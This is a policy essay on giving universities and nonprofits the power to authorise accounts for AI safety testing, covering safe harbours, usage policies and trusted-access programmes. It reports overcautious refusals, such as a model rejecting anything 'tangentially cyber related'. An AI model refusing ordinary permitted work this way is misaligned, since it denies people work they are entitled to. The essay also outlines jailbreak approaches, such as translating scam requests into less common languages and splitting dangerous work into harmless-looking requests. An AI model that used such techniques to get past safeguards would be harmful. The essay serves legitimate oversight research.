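# Letting universities and nonprofits authorise accounts for AI safety testing

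## Why do people who test AI models need the developer's permission?

Commercial AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on computers that their developers control, so everyone else needs an account to use them. Academics, journalists and independent specialists who test these models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour often break the developer's rules and can lose their accounts as a result. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers let trusted universities and nonprofits decide who may run such tests.

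### How an outsider reaches a model

Most people open an account on a website and type into a chat window. Researchers often prefer the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Each request includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the account, so the developer can link every prompt and answer to a customer. Customers who open an account accept the terms of service, a contract that requires them to follow the usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. A customer who breaks the usage policy therefore breaches the contract, and the developer may close the account or, in principle, sue.

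Enforcement is partly automatic. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and separate filters block others. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* also describes a mix of automated detection and human review, and Google's help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked request is not by itself a violation, but if the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. At Google, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, not only on its AI products.

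All this gives developers more control over outside scrutiny than most technology companies have had. Longpre and colleagues point out that anyone can use a search engine without an account and that many social media posts are public, while a model's answers go only to the person who asked. The exception is a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), such as Meta's Llama. Researchers can run these models on their own machines, with no account for the developer to suspend, which was one reason so much testing concentrated on Llama in early 2024. But this doesn't help researchers who want to know what answers a closed product is giving millions of people today.

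Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model that refuses to write a scam text message in English will also refuse in languages with little written material online. She translates one request into a dozen languages, sends each version fifty times, counts the refusals and deletes the output, so no one receives a scam message. But the developer's records show an account that asked for a scam six hundred times and kept changing language, which is roughly what a scammer looking for a way past the filters would do. The researcher differs from the scammer in what she does with the output, which the developer can't see.

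Tests with no forbidden content can also run into trouble. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on chatbots that answer consumers' health questions, lists rate limits, bot detection and the threat of account termination among the barriers to evaluating them at scale. Bot detection may block a script that asks hundreds of ordinary medical questions through the website. The API is easier to use, but testing through it may miss behaviour that depends on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations or on safety layers that exist only on the website.

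### Red teaming, good faith and safe harbours

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation's systems. AI researchers use it more loosely. Longpre and colleagues, for example, apply it to outsiders who test released models with or without the company's explicit consent. Much of the dispute is about testing without that consent.

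Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. The wording comes from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy on security research, which also requires testers to use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the idea beyond security to any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy forbids people to elicit. The definition depends on the tester's purpose and conduct, which are hard to judge from a prompt.

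A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. Researchers want both because a company that has promised not to sue them can still suspend their accounts. In return, under the 2024 proposal, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), stay away from other people's data and avoid disrupting the service. Neither promise would protect anyone who broke the criminal law.

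Eight of the people who wrote the proposal make the case for the technical promise in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that attackers ignore the usage policy, so if honest testers obey it, attackers can explore weaknesses that the testers leave unexamined.

### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues read the published policies of seven developers to see how far they allowed such work. The results are now out of date, since they describe products of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, but they remain the most systematic record of where developers' policies started.

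| Developer | Access for researchers | Legal safe harbour | Reasons given for enforcement | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security research; some model safety research added in January 2024 | None of significance | Yes |
| Google | None | None | Some detail, not specific | No |
| Anthropic | Limited early access | Security research only | None of significance | No |
| Inflection | None | None | Some detail, not specific | Yes |
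| Meta | Yes, through downloadable weights | Security research only | None of significance | No |
| Midjourney | None | None | None of significance | Yes |
| Cohere | None | None, though its policy allowed stress testing if the tester reported the results | None of significance | No |

No developer had a full legal safe harbour for research beyond conventional security. OpenAI came closest, after its staff read a draft of the paper, but the authors still found the scope ambiguous. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which the authors thought removed most of the protection. The comparison covers only what companies had published, so some developers may have quietly restored accounts without a published appeals process, and others may have ignored the process they published.

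The paper gives less evidence about actual enforcement. It reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the people involved. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, published evidence in January 2024 that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his accounts repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because the company also barred credit cards and email addresses. In its terms from the same period, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

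It is a clear case of a company shutting out a critic, but it concerned copyright rather than danger, and Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors.

Longpre and colleagues make the broader claim that such episodes deter other researchers, who delay projects until someone else has gone first, share findings only with close contacts, or pick tamer subjects, such as text instead of more disturbing images. But they warn that this list came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and that the sample was "imperfect" because everyone in it had chosen to do safety research. It left out anyone who had been frightened off entirely, so the paper could understate the problem, and nobody can use it to calculate how many researchers are deterred. They also observed that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", and they cite dozens of published studies in which researchers broke through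 models' safeguards, so the rules did not stop everyone.

### What has changed since

Later publications do not separately confirm the claim that threatened bans suppress safety research. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers without connections at leading laboratories feared for their job prospects as well as their accounts, again based on conversations. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the original authors, repeated the finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then presented the claim about bans to state lawmakers, citing prior work.

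The written rules are easier to check, and at the three largest developers they still require permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The first phrase, which OpenAI does not define, was already in its *Usage policies* (2025). The current policies allow research and "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits, mainly on using the results to train rival models, and OpenAI may grant partners exceptions case by case. OpenAI decides where ordinary evaluation ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. Anyone who runs a service that gives third parties direct access to the models must also get OpenAI's approval first, and this might well apply to a university that gave testers access.

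Anthropic forbids users from bypassing its guardrails, for example by jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions), "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates the current version to 12 November 2026 (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*). Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits bypassing safety filters but allows the company to make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, among others. Google's general terms, in ConductAtlas's copy, prohibit jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

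Some developers have improved their policies. Google now takes appeals against account restrictions, which the 2024 survey did not find. OpenAI has started paying for reports of some safety problems outside conventional security, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists conditions that would exclude much research. The flaw must be able to cause material harm, and the report must include clear steps to fix it. A study showing that a model flatters its users, for instance, would be unlikely to qualify.

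The best-documented recent suspensions involved people who were not testing a model's safety. In October 2026 OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher, @log4j, for "Cyber Abuse" after he had used its tools to analyse the software in his own Samsung television. He also lost about $500 of credit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), reported that OpenAI restored the account after eleven days and apologised. In April Anthropic had suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the software agent OpenClaw and an employee of its rival OpenAI, over "suspicious" activity. He had his account back within hours, after his post about it went viral, according to *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026). Both men had an audience, and an unknown graduate student might have waited longer, though that is a guess.

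SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a second-hand summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that five researchers lost their places in an OpenAI programme for vetted security specialists. OpenAI attributed this to a technical error. A researcher whose account stops working may be unable to tell whether a person, a filter or a software fault is responsible.

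There is more evidence of blocked requests than of bans. After Anthropic released its Fable model in June 2026, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) collected complaints from security professionals in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. One of them, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, found that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic expected a later guardrail on Fable to turn away some "benign requests", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). OpenAI makes a similar admission about its automated monitors in *Trusted access for cyber*. Again, most of the people affected wanted to use a model for security work on other software. Their experience shows that filters block honest specialists, though not how many gave up. Safety testers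 probably fare no better, since their prompts can look worse.

The evidence that developers' rules deter safety testing is still mostly anecdotal. The rules cover such testing, and companies enforce them against people with legitimate purposes, but no one has measured how much research has gone undone as a result.

Someone has to tell testers from attackers. This is difficult for developers, and scrapping the rules would not solve the problem. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that a person with a dangerous project can break it into dozens of harmless-looking requests, and that a system built to spot this pattern may also flag a scientist doing ordinary work. As the headline suggests, calling oneself a researcher does not prove good intent.

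At present the developer decides who may test its model, and a test that finds a flaw is bad publicity for its product. This conflict of interest matters even when the company means well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even invited assessors depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, and so may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) similarly concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which set the terms on which outsiders may examine them.

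## What would be delegated, and how would it work?

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers delegate part of this decision to partner organisations, which could be universities, government bodies or civil society groups. The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and leaves many details open. Each partner would make an agreement with the developer, have its own API keys and decide which researchers in its network could use them. The developer could use the keys to trace any misuse to the partner that had approved the researcher, and that partner would be responsible for it. The developer would not have to "fully relinquish access control", though the proposal doesn't list the controls the developer would keep.

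They call this pre-review because the approval comes before the testing. As a fallback for developers that refuse to share the decision, they propose letting researchers appeal after a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers.

The authors expect partners to handle more applicants than the developers' own programmes could. They suspect that developers had put few resources into reading applications, and some applicants never heard back. A university already knows its staff and students, and the authors think partners would review applications in exchange for wider participation in red teaming. They cite as a precedent the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

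They also hope to reduce favouritism. They report a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. This evidence again comes from informal conversations, and OpenAI may have chosen applicants more fairly than researchers thought.

The authors concede that the scheme could have "severe limitations" if developers chose only a few partners or left out the more critical organisations. A developer could still exclude a critic by turning down the university where the critic works. To address this, the authors propose that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing power and AI models, help draw up the list of partners. The list would include trusted universities around the world and nonprofits already involved in NAIRR, such as AI2, EleutherAI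 and MLCommons. But the commitment would be voluntary, so a developer could still refuse to sign with anyone on the list.

### Earlier proposals for outside review

Two of the paper's authors, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, had suggested a weaker version two years earlier. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Foundation Models Review Board. (Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.) The problem was different then, because Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models, so most outsiders could not test them at all, with or without permission.

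Under their plan, a developer would announce which models were available and which research it considered most urgent. A researcher would reply with a two- or three-page proposal describing the goals, the type of access needed and a plan for handling the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would judge the proposal. The board would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer would decide.

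The developer could ignore the advice, but other researchers would be able to see that it had. The authors expected the board's discussions to change a developer's mind in some cases, which seems plausible, at least for a company that cares about its standing among researchers. They kept the developer on the board because they feared the board could otherwise become "untethered to reality", but they also thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers.

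In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) focused on what researchers could do once they had access. They reviewed published safety research, interviewed researchers about their needs, and recommended that developers build a "research API" with more functions than the one customers use. It would let researchers see how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, train it further on their own data, compare related models of different sizes, and keep using an old version after the developer replaced it. Only the most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive functions.

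Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board "independent of the firm's own research activities" could decide on each project, wording that would allow a board inside the company. They also considered using an outside organisation as an intermediary, like the Stanford board, but warned that it might break competition law, make it too hard for newcomers to enter AI research, or concentrate power in the leading companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published their paper, put a similar idea to the US government. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, notes the centre's support for a secure research API with tiers based on trust, integrated with NAIRR.

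The 2024 proposal gives outsiders more say over which testers are admitted than these two plans do, but it calls for less access once testers are admitted. Longpre and colleagues treat deeper access as a separate improvement that developers could add later.

### Who would hold each power?

Authorising an account involves at least seven powers, and a developer could hand over some of them and keep the rest. The table shows who might hold each one in three arrangements. Partial delegation follows the 2024 proposal, and the advice-only arrangement follows the 2022 review board. Full delegation comes closest to the recommendation in Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) that developers should not be "the final arbiter" of which researchers get privileged access.

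| Power | Full delegation | Partial delegation | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing vetting bodies | An outside organisation, such as a public agency | Developer, with help from NAIRR | Not settled; the developer has a seat on the board |
| Setting criteria | Vetting body | Developer sets the limits, vetting body fills in the rest | Board, guided by the developer's research priorities |
| Deciding on applicants | Vetting body | Vetting body | Developer, after the board's recommendation |
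| Issuing keys | Vetting body, from a supply that the developer provides | Developer gives keys to the vetting body, which passes them on | Developer |
| Setting the depth of access | Vetting body | Developer | Developer, after the board's recommendation |
| Monitoring use | Vetting body, using the developer's records | Both | Developer |
| Revoking access | Vetting body | Either | Developer |

Several of these entries are inferences. For example, Longpre and colleagues clearly let partners decide which applicants to accept, but they don't say who would set the criteria or who could cancel a key.

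Even under full delegation, the developer could switch off a key that the vetting body had authorised, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Delegation would change only whether a contract or a law forbade this. Mozilla doubted that voluntary arrangements would be enough. Companies had broken voluntary commitments to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to models before their release, so Mozilla suggested that governments might have to make outside access compulsory.

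Under partial delegation, a developer that chooses the vetting bodies and can revoke any key can undo any decision those bodies make. A university negotiating such an agreement would therefore need to examine the revocation terms closely, especially whether the developer must give reasons and who settles disputes. Without such safeguards, the university's approval would be little more than a recommendation.

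### How deep would the access go?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, designed for outside evaluators who check, mostly before release, whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for such evaluators without defining the term, and the levels are an attempt to define it.

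At Access Level 1 (AL1), or black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, as customers do. They also get things customers don't, including a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, a view of the model's step-by-step reasoning, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. AL2, or grey-box access, also lets evaluators see the probabilities behind each word of the answer and train the model further on their own data. At AL3, or white-box access, they can also examine and change the calculations inside the model and inspect the filters directly.

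The levels also set what information evaluators would get and how long they would have. Evaluators at AL1 would see the developer's standing instructions to the model and a list of its safety measures, while those at AL3 would also see full internal test reports. All three levels allow at least 20 working days, and AL3 allows more. In practice, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

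Most of the testers Longpre and colleagues have in mind would need less than AL1. They want to know how a released product behaves for the public, so they need an ordinary key, with the filters on, and an assurance that the developer won't suspend it. Mozilla recommends that researchers testing a released model use the ordinary commercial API or the public website, because a company might supply a slightly different model through a special research service. Keys that identify their users as testers raise a milder version of the same concern.

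It is less clear what should happen when a filter blocks an approved tester's request. Longpre and colleagues want to protect accounts from "moderation or suspension", which could mean letting approved requests through the filters. If the filter stays on, the researcher learns that the product blocked the request, which is useful, but does not learn what the model would have written without the filter. Developers can make exceptions. Mozilla reports that companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic provided access exempt from their moderation processes for a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. The organisers supplied this access on secure laptops, and 2,244 people took part.

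Mistakes in vetting become more dangerous as access gets deeper. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model that never refuses to help with a cyberattack. At AL2, evaluators might work out details of the model's design from its word probabilities, and at AL3 they might even reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain these risks with measures such as confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts that shut down automatically. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, but knew of no outside evaluation of a closed model at AL3.

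Vetting bodies could therefore approve ordinary keys themselves, while developers kept the decision on AL1 and above, at least at first. Much useful testing would need only ordinary keys. Bucknall and Trager found that most evaluations of 2023 models needed little more than the ability to send large numbers of prompts, though the researchers they interviewed expected evaluations of future models to require deeper access.

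### An application from start to finish

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example, who wanted to know whether a model would write scam messages in less common languages, is a doctoral student at a partner university and applies to its vetting office. The office could use much the same form that Longpre and colleagues outline in an appendix, which a developer might use to register research projects. The form covers the researchers' names and affiliations, the focus and dates of the project, and any sensitive topics that break the usage policy. She enters her plan to send the 600 requests between March and May, and names fraud as the sensitive topic.

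Two reviewers read the application. They ask whether the message has to name a real bank, and she replaces the name with an invented one. They approve ordinary access with the filters on, because she is studying what the public can get from the product. She agrees to the proposal's rules for good-faith researchers.

The university gives the researcher a key and records her name and project next to it. Mozilla describes the 2024 scheme as giving each organisation "a specific API key", but if all the university's researchers shared one key, the developer could block it over a single suspicious project and cut off everyone else. A separate key for each project would avoid this. The developer would know that the key belonged to the university, but would not need to know who the researcher was or what she was testing, which might matter to a student who hopes to work for the developer one day.

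In the second week, after about 200 requests, the developer's monitoring system flags the key for repeated attempts at fraud. The developer might suspend an ordinary account at this point, but here it contacts the university first. Longpre and colleagues suggest three checks for registered projects, which would also work in this case. The developer would check whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the violations fit the stated topic and dates, and whether there is any sign that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw without telling the developer. Her scam messages pass all three checks, but a request for malware from the same key would fail the second.

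That second check is hard because the university has the research plan and the developer has the prompts, so one has to share with the other. If the university sends the plan, the developer finds out what she is testing before she has finished. If the developer sends the prompts, the university needs someone who can judge them, in this case in twelve languages. The 2024 proposal doesn't resolve this. In the appendix's version, which combines registration with appeals, the developer has the form and does the checking. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and send its reasons to the student's supervisor. She could then appeal, with a suggested time limit of about 30 days, which would use up a third of her three-month project.

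Suppose instead that the developer is satisfied and the key stays active. She finds that the model refused all fifty requests in English but wrote the scam message 31 times out of fifty in one of the other languages. She reports this to the developer, keeps the details confidential for the agreed period, and then publishes. The university cancels the key when the project ends.

### Could NAIRR run a pilot?

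Longpre and colleagues suggested NAIRR for a trial because it already brought developers and nonprofits together. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Companies and public bodies contribute computing power, data and models, and researchers apply to NSF to use them. By NSF's count, the pilot has since included more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners.

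The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. In September NSF announced an operations centre to run it, with an award of $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). Two computing centres will do the work, with the San Diego Supercomputer Center in charge and the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. They will coordinate the organisations that provide resources, build a national portal, and train and support users. NAIRR's official goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", but neither announcement mentions vetting safety testers or negotiating with developers about usage policies.

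The pilot included some support for safety work. According to Mozilla, OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million in credits, of which $1 million was for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Microsoft contributed $20 million in computing credits and access to OpenAI's models for work on trustworthy AI. Anthropic offered ten researchers access for projects related to climate change, but ruled out evaluations of Claude or research on it.

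So NAIRR has probably helped pay for some safety evaluations. But credits only pay for the use of a model and don't by themselves permit requests that the usage policy forbids. Neither NSF nor Mozilla describes NAIRR approving an account for testing that a developer's rules would otherwise have blocked, and NAIRR has probably never done so.

NAIRR would still be useful in a trial, partly because it has an established application process and working relationships with several developers. It would need new agreements on suspensions, and someone to deal with flagged keys. It would also have to look beyond the United States, since the pilot supported US-based researchers, while Longpre and colleagues wanted universities from other countries among the partners. A more basic difficulty is that involving a public body does not prevent a developer from deciding what outsiders may examine. Anthropic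 took part in NAIRR, but its terms still kept its own model off limits to evaluators.

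## Who decides today which researchers get access?

Since 2024 the largest developers have built parts of the system that Longpre and colleagues asked for. They take applications from organisations, check their credentials, and let each organisation's administrators grant access. But these trusted access programmes, which give verified users fewer restrictions than the public, mostly serve people who want to use a model for security or biology, rather than people who want to test the model itself. Developers still choose which organisations to admit and can remove them later. In 2026 the US government had more influence over those choices than any other outside body.

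### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the filters that block some security work, such as confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
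| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An owner or administrator submits one application for the whole organisation. If Anthropic approves it, administrators on most business plans decide which colleagues get access, without asking Anthropic about each one. In the two higher tiers, they can add only members of the team they named in the application. Administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it complies again.

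A university may apply for access and could then choose which of its own security staff to include, much as an employer can with any software licence. It would have more difficulty giving access to researchers at other institutions, which a partner would do under the 2024 proposal. Anthropic limits approved organisations to internal work by default, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Outside researchers aren't exactly customers, so Anthropic might make an exception, but the university would have to ask.

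Individuals, such as independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards, can apply only for Defense Access. They need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

Anthropic also sets conditions on how members work. It keeps records of their prompts and answers to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Defense Access requires organisations to use multi-factor login and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, members of that tier will need a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A bank probably already has most of this in place, but a five-person nonprofit may not.

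Outside bodies have some indirect influence because Anthropic accepts their judgements as evidence of competence. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show, for example, that it is a full member of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, or that it is accredited by CREST, an industry body for security testers. Recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability also counts. Anthropic warns that even the right evidence does not guarantee approval. Someone could build a similar credential for AI safety testers, and developers might find it easier to accept than full delegation.

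An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including a main business outside defensive security, a legal environment in which someone could force the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides those applications.

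### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its equivalent as a pilot in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the code or break into it. The company decided to rely on users' identity and track record as well as their prompts. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only programme.

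In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants. Eight were banks or investment firms, most of the others sold technology or security products, and none was a university. This makes sense for a programme meant to protect important computer systems, but it means OpenAI built its vetting around companies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* compares how the model handled a request for code to exploit a known flaw with and without trusted access. The default model either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or refused and offered safer help, such as a program to detect vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model set up a deliberately vulnerable server and wrote code to attack it. OpenAI also made GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group of approved partners. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber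 for more permissive security workflows* quotes the company as saying it trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work and accepts individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and, with a few exceptions, accepts only businesses and other organisations. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so individuals generally can't get looser versions. OpenAI reviews every request and considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives it a lot of room for judgement. As at Anthropic, the organisation's owner then turns on access for chosen colleagues or projects,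 and isn't allowed to share it with outsiders.

To get access from OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. If the check fails, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or explain the reason for it. After correcting an error in its verification process, the company removed some individual members, who had to apply again with no guarantee of regaining access.

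### Access for biologists

Both companies control biology more tightly than security. Anthropic's generally available Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could also help someone cause harm. For now, biologists and chemists can use its Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company is setting up a programme with the US government that will give life-science professionals its more powerful Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. In September the programme was still invite-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*.

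OpenAI first offered looser safeguards through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. It has since added a form for organisations to request access to its mainline models for biology, and a separate family of models called GPT-Rosalind. Labs at US universities can apply for GPT-Rosalind under an academic plan, in which the lead scientist controls access within the lab. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the plan excludes the API, which rules out the kind of automated testing that many evaluations need. Approval for one lab does not cover the rest of its university.

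OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is unusually explicit about who is responsible for misuse. An organisation must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the organisation's credentials, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. OpenAI may suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary. A university that signed would accept much of the responsibility that the 2024 proposal gives to partners, but OpenAI would still decide whether the university and its research qualified.

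### Using a model and testing its safeguards

The word "access" covers two permissions that are easy to confuse. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, needs looser safeguards so that the model will write working attack code without refusing. A safety tester wants to find out whether a member of the public could trick the model into writing that code, so she needs the safeguards left on and a promise that she won't lose her account for trying to defeat them.

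The security and biology programmes only loosen safeguards. Anthropic's Red Team Access, despite its name, is for using Claude to attack other computer systems. Anthropic's full usage policy still applies at every tier, including the ban on bypassing guardrails without authorisation. The programme also leaves Claude's safeguards in other fields, such as biology, unchanged. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Researchers don't own OpenAI's models, and the company's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a Daybreak member would still need separate permission to attack the models' safeguards.

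Looser safeguards can still help some safety research. If a filter blocks half the questions in a test of how well a model finds software flaws, the score will be too low. Membership could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help the doctoral student with the scam messages, because she is studying the filters that the public encounters.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes two options for researchers who want to test the company's safeguards without having their accounts flagged. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, the company labels their account. Everyone else can apply to its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic states in writing that the internal route requires a personal connection, whereas Longpre and colleagues only suspected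 that connections helped applicants at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is open to people without such connections, but Anthropic selects the participants. They may not disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them, and they must keep the test questions and the details of the filters confidential. These terms may suit someone who wants a reward and a fix, but they are a poor fit for an academic who has to publish. They also let the company block an embarrassing result.

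Government testers have had more success getting access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Under agreements with the company, both attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks, and found a range of weaknesses. In April, OpenAI gave both bodies GPT-5.4-Cyber so they could evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards. Developers can clearly permit this work when they want to, but in both cases the developer itself approved the testers.

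### Research credits and free seats

Credit programmes are open to many more academics. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API use to researchers at academic institutions, other research organisations and nonprofits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. It reviews applications every three months to check that they are relevant and that the applicant and institution are genuine. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 for work on AI safety topics that it considers a high priority. It reviews applications monthly, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not explain rejections.

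Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts these researchers from its usage policy. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think they were suspended by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", so it could fund a red-teaming project and then suspend the researchers' account for carrying it out. Staff might recognise the project and leave the account active, but the terms don't guarantee that.

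Anthropic advises research programmes with many members to set up one account, share out the credits, add or remove people as needed and monitor members' activity. The organisers have much of the day-to-day control that a university partner would have under the 2024 proposal. They also face the same risk as a university with one shared key, since alarming prompts from one project could push the whole account over the threshold.

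Both companies also give scientists free seats, meaning subscriptions to their ordinary products. Anthropic verifies a lead scientist at an academic or nonprofit institution, who can then add other members of the lab. Anthropic says it opened 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats on these terms. Letting the lead scientist choose the other users is probably the simplest form of delegation now in use. But lab members get an ordinary subscription, with no announced permission to test Claude's safeguards.

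OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the first round of access to qualifying researchers at institutions the company selects. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats and decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. A lottery leaves little room for favouritism, although OpenAI still chose the institutions.

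### Awards that universities run themselves

In 2026 Anthropic gave the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute $1 million in API credits to distribute. The university's *U of T Data Sciences Institute to lead initiative awarding $1M* reports that the credits were part of a $10 million commitment to eight Canadian institutions. A scientific review panel will choose "safe, high quality and impactful research", according to the institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*. Projects that use Claude to write software can receive up to $10,000, and other research can receive up to $100,000.

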